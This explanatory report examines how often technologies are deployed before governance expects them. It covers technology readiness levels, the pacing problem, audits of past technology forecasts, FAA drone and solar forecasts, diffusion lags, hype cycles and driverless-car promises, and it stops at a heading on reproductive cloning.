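# How often technologies are deployed sooner than their governance expects

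## What does it mean for a technology to arrive before its governance expects it?

Drones caused less than 10% of casualties in the war in Ukraine in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), which cites the French Institute of International Relations. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera and which often cost only several hundred dollars.

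A technology arrives early when it is deployed, or reaches a measured capability, before the date or stage that a forecast or rule had assumed. Deployment means routine use by people other than the developers, outside tests and demonstrations. Governance includes statutes, agency regulations, treaties, military procurement rules and the commitments companies make about their own products. Not every technology arrives early, since some spread quickly without surprising anyone and others have arrived later than regulators expected.

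A technology can be deployed in this sense before it is finished. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) still classes Ukraine's unmanned ground vehicles as experimental. Yet Reuters reported that Ukraine's defence minister counted more than 7,000 missions by such vehicles in January 2026.

### Technology readiness levels

When officials call a technology immature, they may well have in mind a scale called the technology readiness level (TRL). It began at NASA, the US space agency, where a researcher devised a seven-step version in 1974, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes. The modern scale has nine steps, and Mankins (1995) explained in *Technology Readiness Levels* that NASA had conceived it for its own space activities. The steps are listed below in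 plainer words than those in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

| TRL | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles hold, and someone has published them |
| 2 | There is a practical application in view, still speculative |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory work support the critical function |
| 4 | A rough assembly of components works in the laboratory |
| 5 | A better assembly works in a realistic simulated environment |
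| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype works in the actual operating environment |
| 8 | The final system has passed its tests and demonstrations |
| 9 | The final system has succeeded in a real mission |

A TRL applies only to a particular system in a particular setting. *Appendix G Technology Assessment/Insertion*, part of NASA's engineering handbook, says a TRL describes "the performance history of a given system, subsystem, or component". If engineers move a proven system into a new environment or build it into a new architecture, its rating drops to TRL 5, at least initially. Further analysis may raise it to 6 or 7 if the new setting resembles the old one, but NASA insists that the system is no longer at TRL 9.

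The same quadcopter can therefore correctly have two ratings at once. For a hobbyist who races it over a field on a calm day, it is at TRL 9 because it has succeeded many times in its intended setting. If an army wants it to carry explosives through radio jamming in winter, its rating under NASA's procedure drops to about TRL 5. The rating could be lower still if the detonator is untried, because NASA rates a whole system by its least mature part.

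Official buyers use the scale to decide whether a technology is ready for a formal acquisition programme. According to GAO, a technology typically enters one once it reaches at least TRL 6 and preferably TRL 7. If it falls short, GAO says the programme manager should choose a mature alternative, renegotiate the requirements or keep developing the technology. This is sound advice for a fighter aircraft, and GAO has found many programmes in which optimism about immature technology led to delays and higher costs. But a military unit that buys its drones in a shop doesn't go through this review, and Kostiuk and colleagues found that front-line Ukrainian units often devised defences against drones faster than formal procurement could respond.

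A low TRL is poor evidence that a technology will stay out of use, because the scale doesn't measure time and a system can reach level 9, the top level, only after it has operated successfully in real use. Héder (2017) traced how the European Union turned the scale into a tool of innovation policy, and found that it became less concrete as it spread beyond space programmes. Héder argues that every discipline needs to tailor the scale before applying it, and that a number of them have not. The scale also fits software poorly. NASA requires thoroughly debugged code and complete documentation at level 9, and a good deal of software with millions of users would probably fail that standard.

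### Four dates and a test

People who disagree about whether a technology came early are often dating its arrival differently. At least four dates matter:

- capability shown, when somebody first demonstrates that the thing works;
- first deployment, when people other than the developers begin to use it routinely;
- mass use, when it becomes ordinary across a large population or a whole army;
- fitting rules in force, when rules suited to the technology take effect.

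Governance lag is the time between a technology's first deployment and the point when rules cover it adequately. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about when that point comes, because general law on negligence, fraud or airspace usually covers some of what people do with a new technology from the start.

The intervals between these dates vary a great deal. The Institute for the Study of War dates the first battlefield use of FPV drones to late 2022 and finds that both armies depended on them by 2023. Cars were in mass use long before suitable rules existed. According to the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies put millions of polluting vehicles on the road before they began to clean them up.

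The expected date of a technology's arrival is harder to find than any of the actual dates, because governments seldom publish forecasts of when a technology will come into use. A reader has to infer what the drafters had in mind from the rules they published. Andrew Askland, introducing Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, remarks that regulations often address "a snapshot of a technology" that is already moving away from their concepts. That snapshot is useful evidence of what the drafters thought they were regulating.

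Whom a rule covers is one clue to what its drafters expected. If a statute binds laboratories and manufacturers but not private users, its drafters probably expected only laboratories and manufacturers to have the technology for a while. The absence of a law is much weaker evidence, because legislators may have failed to foresee the technology, thought existing law was good enough, or failed to win enough votes to pass a new one.

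The date a rule takes effect is more informative. In 1990 California adopted a requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles, starting with model year 1998. The regulators were betting that workable vehicles would exist by then. They also scheduled a review every two years, and the reviews led to repeated delays and revisions. Start dates still need some caution, because they also reflect bargaining and the time companies need to comply.

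Legal definitions can lock in an assumption. When the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it set a scale of duties for polluted states based on the ozone standard then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The Act already required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency replaced the standard in 1997, the scale no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed.

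Some officials say outright that regulation would be premature. This implies that the trouble is still some way off, but nobody can check that unless the official names a year or a stage of development.

A technology counts as arriving early only if the expectation and the deployment can both be dated and the deployment came first. If the expectation concerns a measured capability, the measurement date replaces the deployment date. Both dates must refer to the same kind of event, because a forecast of mass use does not give a date for a laboratory demonstration. If a rule's drafters assumed a stage, such as "after field trials", instead of a year, the deployment must come before that stage. An expectation inferred from a rule's wording deserves less weight than one that a forecaster wrote down.

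Nuclear weapons illustrate the test with two forecasts, one too slow and one too fast. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that some US policymakers expected the American monopoly to last indefinitely, or at least for the foreseeable future. The Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949. This proved them wrong, but "the foreseeable future" has no year attached, so the size of their error can't be measured. President Kennedy gave a number and a date, predicting that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the weapons by the 1970s. The technology spread far more slowly than he feared. By Vermeer's count, only ten states have ever acquired the weapons, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Such forecasts are hard to score, though, because fear of proliferation helped to produce the treaties and controls that may have kept the number down.

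### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars of technology worried about timing long before the recent cases. The pacing problem is the claim that law and oversight change more slowly than the technologies they govern. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) quotes the usual formulation from Gary Marchant, an editor of the 2011 volume, who described a "growing gap between the pace of science and technology" and the slower response of legal and ethical oversight.

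The argument is that legislators write statutes as though technology will not change, while the institutions that could revise those statutes have become slower. US agencies must support each new regulation with more analysis than they once did, and legislatures rarely return to a subject, often only after a crisis. Courts also fall behind. In 2001 the federal appeals court in the Microsoft antitrust case complained that it was judging conduct six years old, in an industry where six years was a very long time.

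Examples like that are individually persuasive, and they make up most of the evidence, along with experts in many fields saying that the law has fallen behind in theirs. But few people write articles about laws that kept up, so this evidence can establish that long lags happen but not how often.

The pacing problem also differs from early arrival. It is a gap between two speeds, whereas early arrival is a gap between when a technology arrives and when somebody expected it. A legislature can see a technology coming for twenty years and still do nothing, so that governance lags far behind even though the technology did not arrive early. A technology can also arrive a decade ahead of forecasts and cause little legal trouble if general law happens to fit it.

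The Collingridge dilemma explains why even a diligent regulator struggles to time rules well. David Collingridge set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and Genus and Stirling (2018) quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, when control is still possible, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Control becomes expensive largely because other technologies come to depend on the new one, so changing it means changing them as well. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

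Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, break the dilemma down into assumptions about time, knowledge and power. They doubt that these assumptions hold as well as they once did, because so much research now has a practical purpose from the outset, which gives assessors something to examine early. They also point out that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This gap matters because a regulator who acts soon after first deployment may still be in time if "late" means mass use, but has already missed the chance if it means first deployment.

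Collingridge devoted much of his work to remedies for the dilemma. He recommended keeping several technical options open, favouring choices that people can correct later, and preferring systems of many small units to systems of a few enormous ones. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect these remedies.

Experience since 1980 supports the remedies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial democracies have controlled many environmental and safety risks well, partly because a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. For example, regulators could understand soot without understanding every new engine. Control tended to lag and then catch up, which the article counts as success only where the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. It also names kinds of risk that regulators have handled less well,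 including those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities".

If regulators can catch up, some of the delay may be deliberate. Winickoff and King advise governments to begin with flexible methods and consider more formal ones as a technology matures. Their article, *Why innovation needs smarter governance, not just faster tech*, appears on the blog of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) but does not state its official view. They argue that trying to write the perfect law at the start slows down both innovation and regulation. A rule written too soon can also lock in an inferior design. On this view, a long governance lag may not be a failure, and counting every lag as a mistake will overstate the problem.

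The objection is a good one against the pacing problem but much weaker against early arrival, because a regulator who waits for information also expects it to come while there is still time to use it. That expectation may be reasonable, but it fails when mass use follows first deployment so closely that the technology becomes entrenched just as the evidence arrives.

Some rules are capability-triggered, meaning they take effect once a technology reaches a stated level of performance (the capability threshold), whatever the date. GAO's gate at TRL 6 or 7 resembles such a rule, and so do frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI developers tie safeguards to capability thresholds.

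## When old technology forecasts are checked, were they too early or too late?

Researchers who check old technology forecasts usually find that a large share of the predicted technologies had not arrived by the stated date. Few have asked how many arrived early. The evidence is therefore much better on late technologies than on early ones, and the small number of recorded early arrivals doesn't show that they are rare.

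"Too early" and "too late" are easy to confuse, because when a forecast date is too early, the technology arrives later than predicted. If the technology arrives before the forecast date, the forecaster was too cautious.

### What the audits found

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. People with general technical training did at most slightly better than others, and specialists in the relevant field had no advantage. Forecasters were worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself, which is a problem for regulators, who mostly regulate effects.

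In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each of them on a five-point scale. An innovation passed if the experts, on average, rated it at least a good prediction that had come true. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% passed. The experts gave high ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of the lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

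Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident, though he grants that the book is ambiguous. His best evidence is their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one equal a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the first list were more likely than that.

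About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications passed, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes this to computers and communications equipment already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favourable result. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from works by five authors, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army technologists rated how far the predictions had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, cyber operations and command averaged 0.87, while predictions about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

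Information technology again scored highest, but part of its lead is an artefact. The lowest-scoring category, weapons that fire at visible targets, had only nine predictions, and some of them contradicted each other. For example, one author expected aircraft to carry electromagnetic guns and another expected that they would not, so one of them had to be wrong.

The Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became Bryce, carried out two more audits as part of its work for the Pentagon. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) covers the first round, of about 300 forecasts. Co-author Carie Mullins led a second round in 2012. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology*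 (2026). In both rounds, forecasters who extended numerical trends did better than those who relied on opinion. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

A forecast counted as a success only if the event came close to the predicted year, with an allowed error of 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

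Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, later paid for a similar study of forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 of them, including 128 about technology. Of the technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded. She estimated random guesses would succeed 21% of the time.

Mullins found no loss of accuracy in forecasts of more than 20 years, but her success rule allows larger errors in longer-range forecasts. A ten-year forecast can be off by three years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast can be off by nine. She also tried to predict which forecasts were accurate with a statistical model, but no combination of the forecasts' attributes worked.

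Japan has the longest unbroken series of such forecasts. About every five years since 1971, its government has asked experts when each of hundreds of technologies will arrive over the following 30 years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questionnaire at least twice and see a summary of the group's answers in between, which tends to make their opinions converge.

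In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reported that panels judged that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had at least partly come true. A later follow-up, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), again found about 70%, this time for 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys.

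These figures depend heavily on counting topics that came true only "in part". The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports how each of the first five surveys had turned out after 20 years. Panels judged that 28% of the first survey's topics had fully come true, but only 10% of the fifth's. The share that had partly come true rose from 36% to 58%.

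This doesn't necessarily mean Japan's forecasters got worse. The later surveys asked more often about widespread adoption, which is hard to judge, and panels tended to settle on "partly". Some topics also weren't due yet, because the surveys look 30 years ahead.

### Why a deadline hides early arrivals

Suppose a forecaster predicts in 1991 that armies will have a certain weapon by 2020. If an assessor checks in 2020 whether the weapon exists, the answer is yes whether it appeared in 2019 or in 1995. The assessor learns that the weapon wasn't late, but not whether it came 25 years early.

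Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had the system at TRL 8, on sale, or in at least experimental use. Under the 30% window, the weapon in the example would count as a success only if it appeared between about 2011 and 2029, so its arrival in 1995 would count as a failure. This difference in scoring is probably one reason the two audits got such different results for long-range forecasts (76% and 14%), neither of which is a general rate of accuracy.

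Kott and Perconti reasonably scored readiness rather than deployment, because whether an army fields a weapon depends partly on whether it has a war to fight, and they wanted to judge the technology separately from the politics. This measure suits a research manager better than a regulator, because a weapon can pass all its tests and then go unused for years.

Assessors in Japan did not compare predicted years with actual years, because the actual year was often hard to determine. Yokoo describes one case that such scoring would miss. Just before February 1997, the sixth survey asked experts when scientists would be able to clone livestock from an ordinary body cell, and their central estimate was 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep that February, so the estimate was about 18 years too late. Yokoo blames the method, because a survey that reports the middle answer hides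 the few respondents who expect a breakthrough.

Experts have kept postponing their forecasts for other topics in the same surveys. In every survey, they have given a later date by which doctors will be able to stop cancers from spreading through the body.

Assessors sometimes mark a forecast as failed even though people got what it predicted in another form. The fifth survey forecast that an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system that could also carry data, would cover almost every country by 2004. The panel marked this as unrealised because another technology had taken its place. Assessors gave that reason for around 30% of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys. A regulator who cares about what people can do, rather than which equipment they use, would count some of these topics as realised, possibly early.

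Audits that start from a list of predictions also miss technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this and argue that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as predicting one that never arrives.

Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked for technologies that forecasters had missed. He found that only four of the "breakthrough technologies" picked by the magazine *MIT Technology Review* had sales above $10 billion. Eight technologies that the magazine had not picked also passed that level, three of them with sales above $100 billion. By this count, the magazine missed two thirds of the technologies with sales above $10 billion. But Funk measured market size, so his result doesn't show how early any of them came.

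The Japanese surveys seem to have had a similar gap for AI. Kishimoto and Tomizawa searched the whole series for topics that mention AI and found 14 in the 1992 survey, one in 2005, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025 (*Trends in Science and Technology Forecasts from a Delphi Survey Search on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025, title translated from Japanese). A keyword search misses topics that describe AI in other words, so the 2010 survey may have included some. Still, that survey looked about 30 years ahead, and ChatGPT came out 12 years after it.

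| Audit | What counted as success | Can it show an early arrival? | Can it show a technology nobody forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | A good enough average rating from eight experts | No | No |
| Kott and Perconti | Ready, on sale or in trial use by 2020 | No | No |
| Yokoo | A panel's view that the topic had come true, fully or in part | Only in single cases such as Dolly | No |
| Fye and colleagues | The event came within the 30% window | Yes | No |
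| Mullins | The event came within the 30% window | Yes | No |
| Funk | Sales above $10 billion | No | Yes |

Fye and colleagues, like Mullins, measured how many years each forecast was off and in which direction, so they could identify events that happened earlier than forecast. Both found that the predicted date was as likely to be too late as too early. This finding covers only events that happened, because an event that never happened has no date to compare with the forecast.

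Mullins could calculate an error in years for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis. If those errors split evenly between early and late, at most 118 events came earlier than forecast, or about 28% of the 423. The rest came on time, late or not at all. The 28% is a rough upper limit for technology, because her sample also includes forecasts of population and economic growth, and Open Philanthropy chose the documents.

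The expert forecasts in her sample erred in both directions. Nearly all came from a 1964 study at RAND, an American research institute. Only 19 of the 58 she analysed had come true, but those 19 events happened on average about six years earlier than predicted, and in the most extreme case 23 years earlier.

Some forecasts may seem to have come true early only because they were loosely worded. For example, the RAND experts predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The sample is also small, and Open Philanthropy itself later found the study's results "difficult to learn from". Still, the study suggests that a panel can be too optimistic about a list as a whole but too cautious about the items that succeed.

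A better design would be to ask forecasters how likely a technology is to arrive by each of several dates, as some organisers of AI forecasting tournaments now do. An early arrival would then count against a forecaster as much as a late one.

### The American drone fleet

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, began forecasting the spread of small civil drones when it had very little data. Within two years it made one forecast that was much too high and another that was much too low.

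In spring 2016, the FAA projected that small drone sales could reach 2.5 million that year and 7 million in 2020 (National Business Aviation Association, 2016). Commercial users would buy 600,000 of them in 2016 and 2.7 million in 2020, according to State Aviation Journal's *FAA Releases 2016 to 2036 Aerospace Forecast*. The agency warned that its numbers were "highly uncertain" and depended on regulation, in a statement quoted by Government Technology.

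These were forecasts of sales, but the FAA counted registrations, which had reached about 410,000 by mid-March 2016, three months after registration opened. The difference between 410,000 and 2.5 million doesn't measure the forecast error, because hobbyists registered once however many drones they owned, and some buyers never registered. Sales are also counted over a year, whereas a fleet is the number of drones in use at a given time, which falls when drones crash or their owners stop using them.

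The sales forecast was still far too high. The FAA had expected commercial sales of 600,000 aircraft in 2016 alone. It put the whole commercial fleet at 42,000 at the end of that year, according to UAS Vision's *FAA Forecasts Growth of Commercial and Hobbyist UAS*. The comparison is fairer for commercial operators because they had to register each aircraft. Crashes and unregistered aircraft can hardly explain such a large gap.

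By 2018 the FAA had in effect dropped its forecast of 7 million drone sales in 2020. The legal news site JD Supra reported that the agency now expected 2.4 million hobbyist drones and 451,800 commercial ones in 2022, fewer than 3 million in total. Sales of 7 million a year would fit a fleet of that size only if the average drone lasted about five months. At the end of 2020, the FAA estimated that Americans had about 1.4 million hobbyist drones and 488,000 commercial ones.

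The FAA's 2018 forecast was much too low for commercial drones. The agency had counted 110,604 in 2017 and expected 158,900 in 2018, a rise of 44%, but there were 277,386 by the end of 2018. In its 2019 forecast, the agency said it had fallen short by almost 80%, though by these figures the fleet was about 75% larger than predicted. By the end of 2020, the fleet had also passed the level forecast for 2022.

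This is an early arrival by the test in the first section, because the forecast and the outcome both have dates and count the commercial fleet. Some of the jump may reflect owners registering drones they already flew. The FAA's forecast also depended partly on its own rules, because it assumed that its limits on flying at night, over people and beyond the pilot's sight would stay as they were.

The FAA's drone forecasts were too high in 2016 but too low in 2018, so lowering the 2018 forecast to correct for the earlier error would have made it less accurate. Its hobbyist forecasts, however, continued to be too high. In 2017 the agency expected more than 3.5 million hobbyist drones by 2021, over twice the number it estimated at the end of 2020.

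### Solar power

Forecasters of solar power were too cautious for well over a decade. The best-known example is the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. Edition after edition projected in its main scenario that yearly installations of solar panels would level off, but they kept rising. The 2010 edition projected a total capacity of about 180 gigawatts in 2024, and the world reached that level around the start of 2015.

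Cost forecasts had the same fault. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. The actual fall was about 15% a year. Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year reduces the cost by about 23%, while a fall of 15% a year reduces it by about 80%.

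The IEA says that its scenarios show what would follow from the policies that governments have adopted or announced, and are not forecasts. Governments later adopted stronger policies, which probably explains some of the gap in installations. It explains less of the gap in costs, which had been falling for decades before 2010. Solar power had the kind of sustained trend that Albright credits for the good forecasts in computing, but most modellers assumed that the trend would slow down.

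Forecasts that consistently err in the same direction can at least be corrected. By the mid-2010s, an official planning for solar power could have compared the last ten editions of the *Outlook* with actual installations and assumed that the next one would also be too low. An official using the FAA's drone forecasts in 2018 could not have made such a correction, when there were only two earlier forecasts to check and both had overestimated growth among hobbyists.

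## How long do technologies usually take to spread, and which ones stalled?

A technology can spread slowly and still arrive earlier than expected. Solar power beat its forecasts for years, but it spread slowly when measured from its invention. Bell Labs, an American research laboratory, made a silicon solar cell in 1954. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, estimates that countries then took 56 years on average to adopt solar power, compared with 51 years for the telephone.

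### From invention to adoption

Economists call the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country the adoption lag. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Later studies of more technologies found similar averages: 42 years for 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), and 41 years for 31 technologies in a study by Fink and colleagues.

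Nobody recorded the year in which each country got its first tractor, so these lags are estimates. What economists do have is figures on how much of a technology each country used over time, such as the number of telephones or the tonnes of steel from a certain kind of furnace. They infer the starting date from the shape of the curve. In simplified form, the equation is:

ln(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

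Here t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The constant a reflects how intensively a country uses the technology, and b is a steady growth rate. The last term makes growth fast at first and slower later. ln(t − τ − D) rises by 0.69 between the first and second years after adoption, but by only 0.05 between the twentieth and twenty-first. If a country's growth is still slowing sharply, it must have adopted the technology recently.

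The method fails if the data start too late to include the bend in the curve. Some estimates date a technology's adoption to well before its invention. Comin and Mestieri kept only the 65% of their estimates that were plausible and precise.

The average is a poor estimate for any particular technology. A tenth of the lags that Comin and Mestieri kept were 8 years or less, and another tenth were 82 years or more. In an earlier draft of their article, Comin and Hobijn (2008) calculated that differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries 18%. The average also includes many poor countries, which usually adopt technologies later than rich ones, so a regulator in a rich country will generally have less time than the average lag.

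### Have the lags become shorter?

Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies have spread faster throughout the past two centuries, so the acceleration began long before computers. According to Comin and Mestieri, the adoption lag shrinks by about 0.8% in Western countries and 1.1% elsewhere for each year later that a technology was invented. Over a century, that cuts the lag by roughly half in the West and by two thirds elsewhere.

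The most recent technologies seem to spread faster still. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of six years for the internet and only two for 4G mobile networks. But they measure some lags from the first demonstration and others from the first deployment, which makes 4G look faster by comparison. The 4G lag starts with the commercial launch in Norway in 2009, whereas the solar power lag starts with the laboratory cell of 1954. For electric cars they use a General Motors prototype from 1973, although people were buying electric cars before 1900.

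Recent technologies that spread slowly are also missing from the data. Fink and colleagues' figures end in 2023, so they could not have found a lag of more than 14 years for 4G, which dates from 2009. If another invention from 2009 takes 40 years to spread, economists can't measure its lag yet. Adoption lags have probably become shorter, because the trend also appears among technologies old enough to avoid this problem, but the latest figures likely exaggerate the change.

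### Slow to arrive, quick to spread

A technology can take decades to reach the market and then spread within a few years, or the reverse. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, measured the two periods separately for 13 energy technologies and consumer products. The first runs from invention to market launch. The second runs from launch to widespread use, which they define as 20% of the largest number ever in use. The median for each period was 18 years, and the median for the whole journey was 32 years. (Medians of two periods need not add up to the median of the total.)

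| Technology and market | Years from invention to launch | Years from launch to widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Car, United States | 23 | 46 |
| Video recorder, United Kingdom | 19 | 8 |
| Mobile phone, United States | 13 | 16 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, United Kingdom | 5 | 27 |
| LCD television, worldwide | 5 | 15 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine, United Kingdom | 41 | 5 |
| Solar power, Germany | 37 | 18 |

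Regulators can use the first period to notice a technology and the second to act before it becomes widespread. British lawmakers had 19 years to notice the video recorder before its launch, but only eight more before it was widely used. They had little notice of the compact fluorescent bulb, but plenty of time to act after its launch.

Regulation was partly responsible for delaying gas turbines. European rules restricted the use of natural gas for power generation from 1975 to 1990. After the restriction ended and Britain opened its electricity market to competition, the turbines took five years to become widespread.

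The car's 69 years are partly due to how "widespread use" is defined. The number of household vehicles in the United States kept growing for most of the twentieth century and reached 258 million in 2014. It first passed a fifth of that number in 1954, when Americans already had more than 50 million vehicles. A legislature that waited for "widespread use" in this sense would have waited far too long.

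International data also show that a technology's arrival in a country is separate from its spread there. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. Yet Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries use technologies about half as intensively as Western ones, and that this gap is wider for newer technologies, even though these arrive sooner.

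All these studies are about technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues left out failures, largely because they needed good data. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with broad coverage across rich and poor countries, and assumed that these represent all the technologies invented in the period. So a regulator can use their averages to learn how long successful technologies took to spread, but not how likely a new one is to succeed.

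### What happened to hyped technologies

To estimate how many technologies fail, researchers need lists drawn up before the outcomes were known. Gartner, an American research firm, has published such lists since 1995. Its analysts place each technology on a curve called the hype cycle, which tracks expectations as they rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and, if the technology survives, slowly recover to a plateau, when the technology reaches mainstream use.

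Most technologies that Gartner tracks on its Hype Cycle don't seem to reach the plateau, the stage of mainstream adoption. In The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, Gartner analyst Mark Raskino says that about 40% eventually do, and that a cycle takes 10 to 30 years.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, looked for a review of the old Hype Cycle lists, found none and wrote his own, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The technologies on the first list had very different outcomes. Object-oriented programming became so common that people stopped noticing it, speech recognition took decades longer than expected to mature, and "emergent computing" disappeared from public discussion.

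The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work. By its estimate, about a fifth of technologies pass through every stage of the cycle, and six in ten of those that enter the trough never recover. Dahlen (2025), a business blogger, reports that 31% of technologies at the peak later become mainstream, after more than seven years on average.

Raskino's 40% covers everything on Gartner's lists, while Dahlen's 31% covers only technologies at the peak. The Economist's "fifth" isn't a success rate, because it leaves out the many technologies that become widespread without a boom and bust. The success rates are all below half.

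These data are also rough. Gartner places a technology on its plateau when businesses understand it and no longer consider it very risky, not when it reaches a certain number of users. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that the data reflect impressions, which makes firm conclusions difficult. For example, Raskino placed cloud computing at the very top of the peak and worried that it was stalling, but The Economist describes it as having spread steadily, without euphoria or a bust.

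Name changes can also cause miscounts. Raskino notes that software rented over the internet went out of fashion under one name and returned under another, so a researcher who follows only the first name will record a failure. Some technologies appear on the lists at odd points or vanish from them. David Gerard, a critic of the hype cycle, points out that smartphones first appeared in 2006, already past the trough. If cycles can last 30 years, some technologies that look like failures may just need more time.

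### Driverless cars

Between 2015 and 2017, several companies promised that cars would soon drive paying passengers without human help. Some named a year, so their promises are easy to check.

| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016: large numbers of driverless cars in commercial ride services | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
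| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Lyft agreed to sell its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, October 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla made no such trip by then |
| General Motors, November 2017: large-scale robotaxi service in big cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise missed the date, and GM stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024 |

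Robotaxis did arrive, but on a much smaller scale than predicted. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a service with no human at the wheel to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Driverless cars provided an estimated 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024, according to Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Zimmer had expected them to provide more than half of his own company's rides by 2021.

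Waymo reported about 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. If robotaxis' share of American ride-hailing trips doubled each year after 2024, it would be about 1% at the end of 2026, and if it tripled, about 2.4%. Robotaxis therefore probably still provide no more than a few percent of these trips in late 2026.

Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (a generalist with a documented record of accurate forecasts). Mayland expected a share of 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, which matches the 2024 figure doubling every year. The median forecast for 2027 among experts on the same panel was 7.3%. Mayland suspected the experts gave too little weight to physical and regulatory barriers, since operators have to expand city by city. He compared AI capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges.

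Driverless cars missed companies' promised dates for mass use by years, but they were first deployed in 2020, before some of those dates. The promises are weak evidence of what neutral forecasters believed, because the companies were competing for investors and engineers.

Lawmakers acted early in this case. Nevada passed a law authorising driverless cars in 2011 and California followed in 2012, eight years before the driverless service in Phoenix opened to the public.

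### Human reproductive cloning

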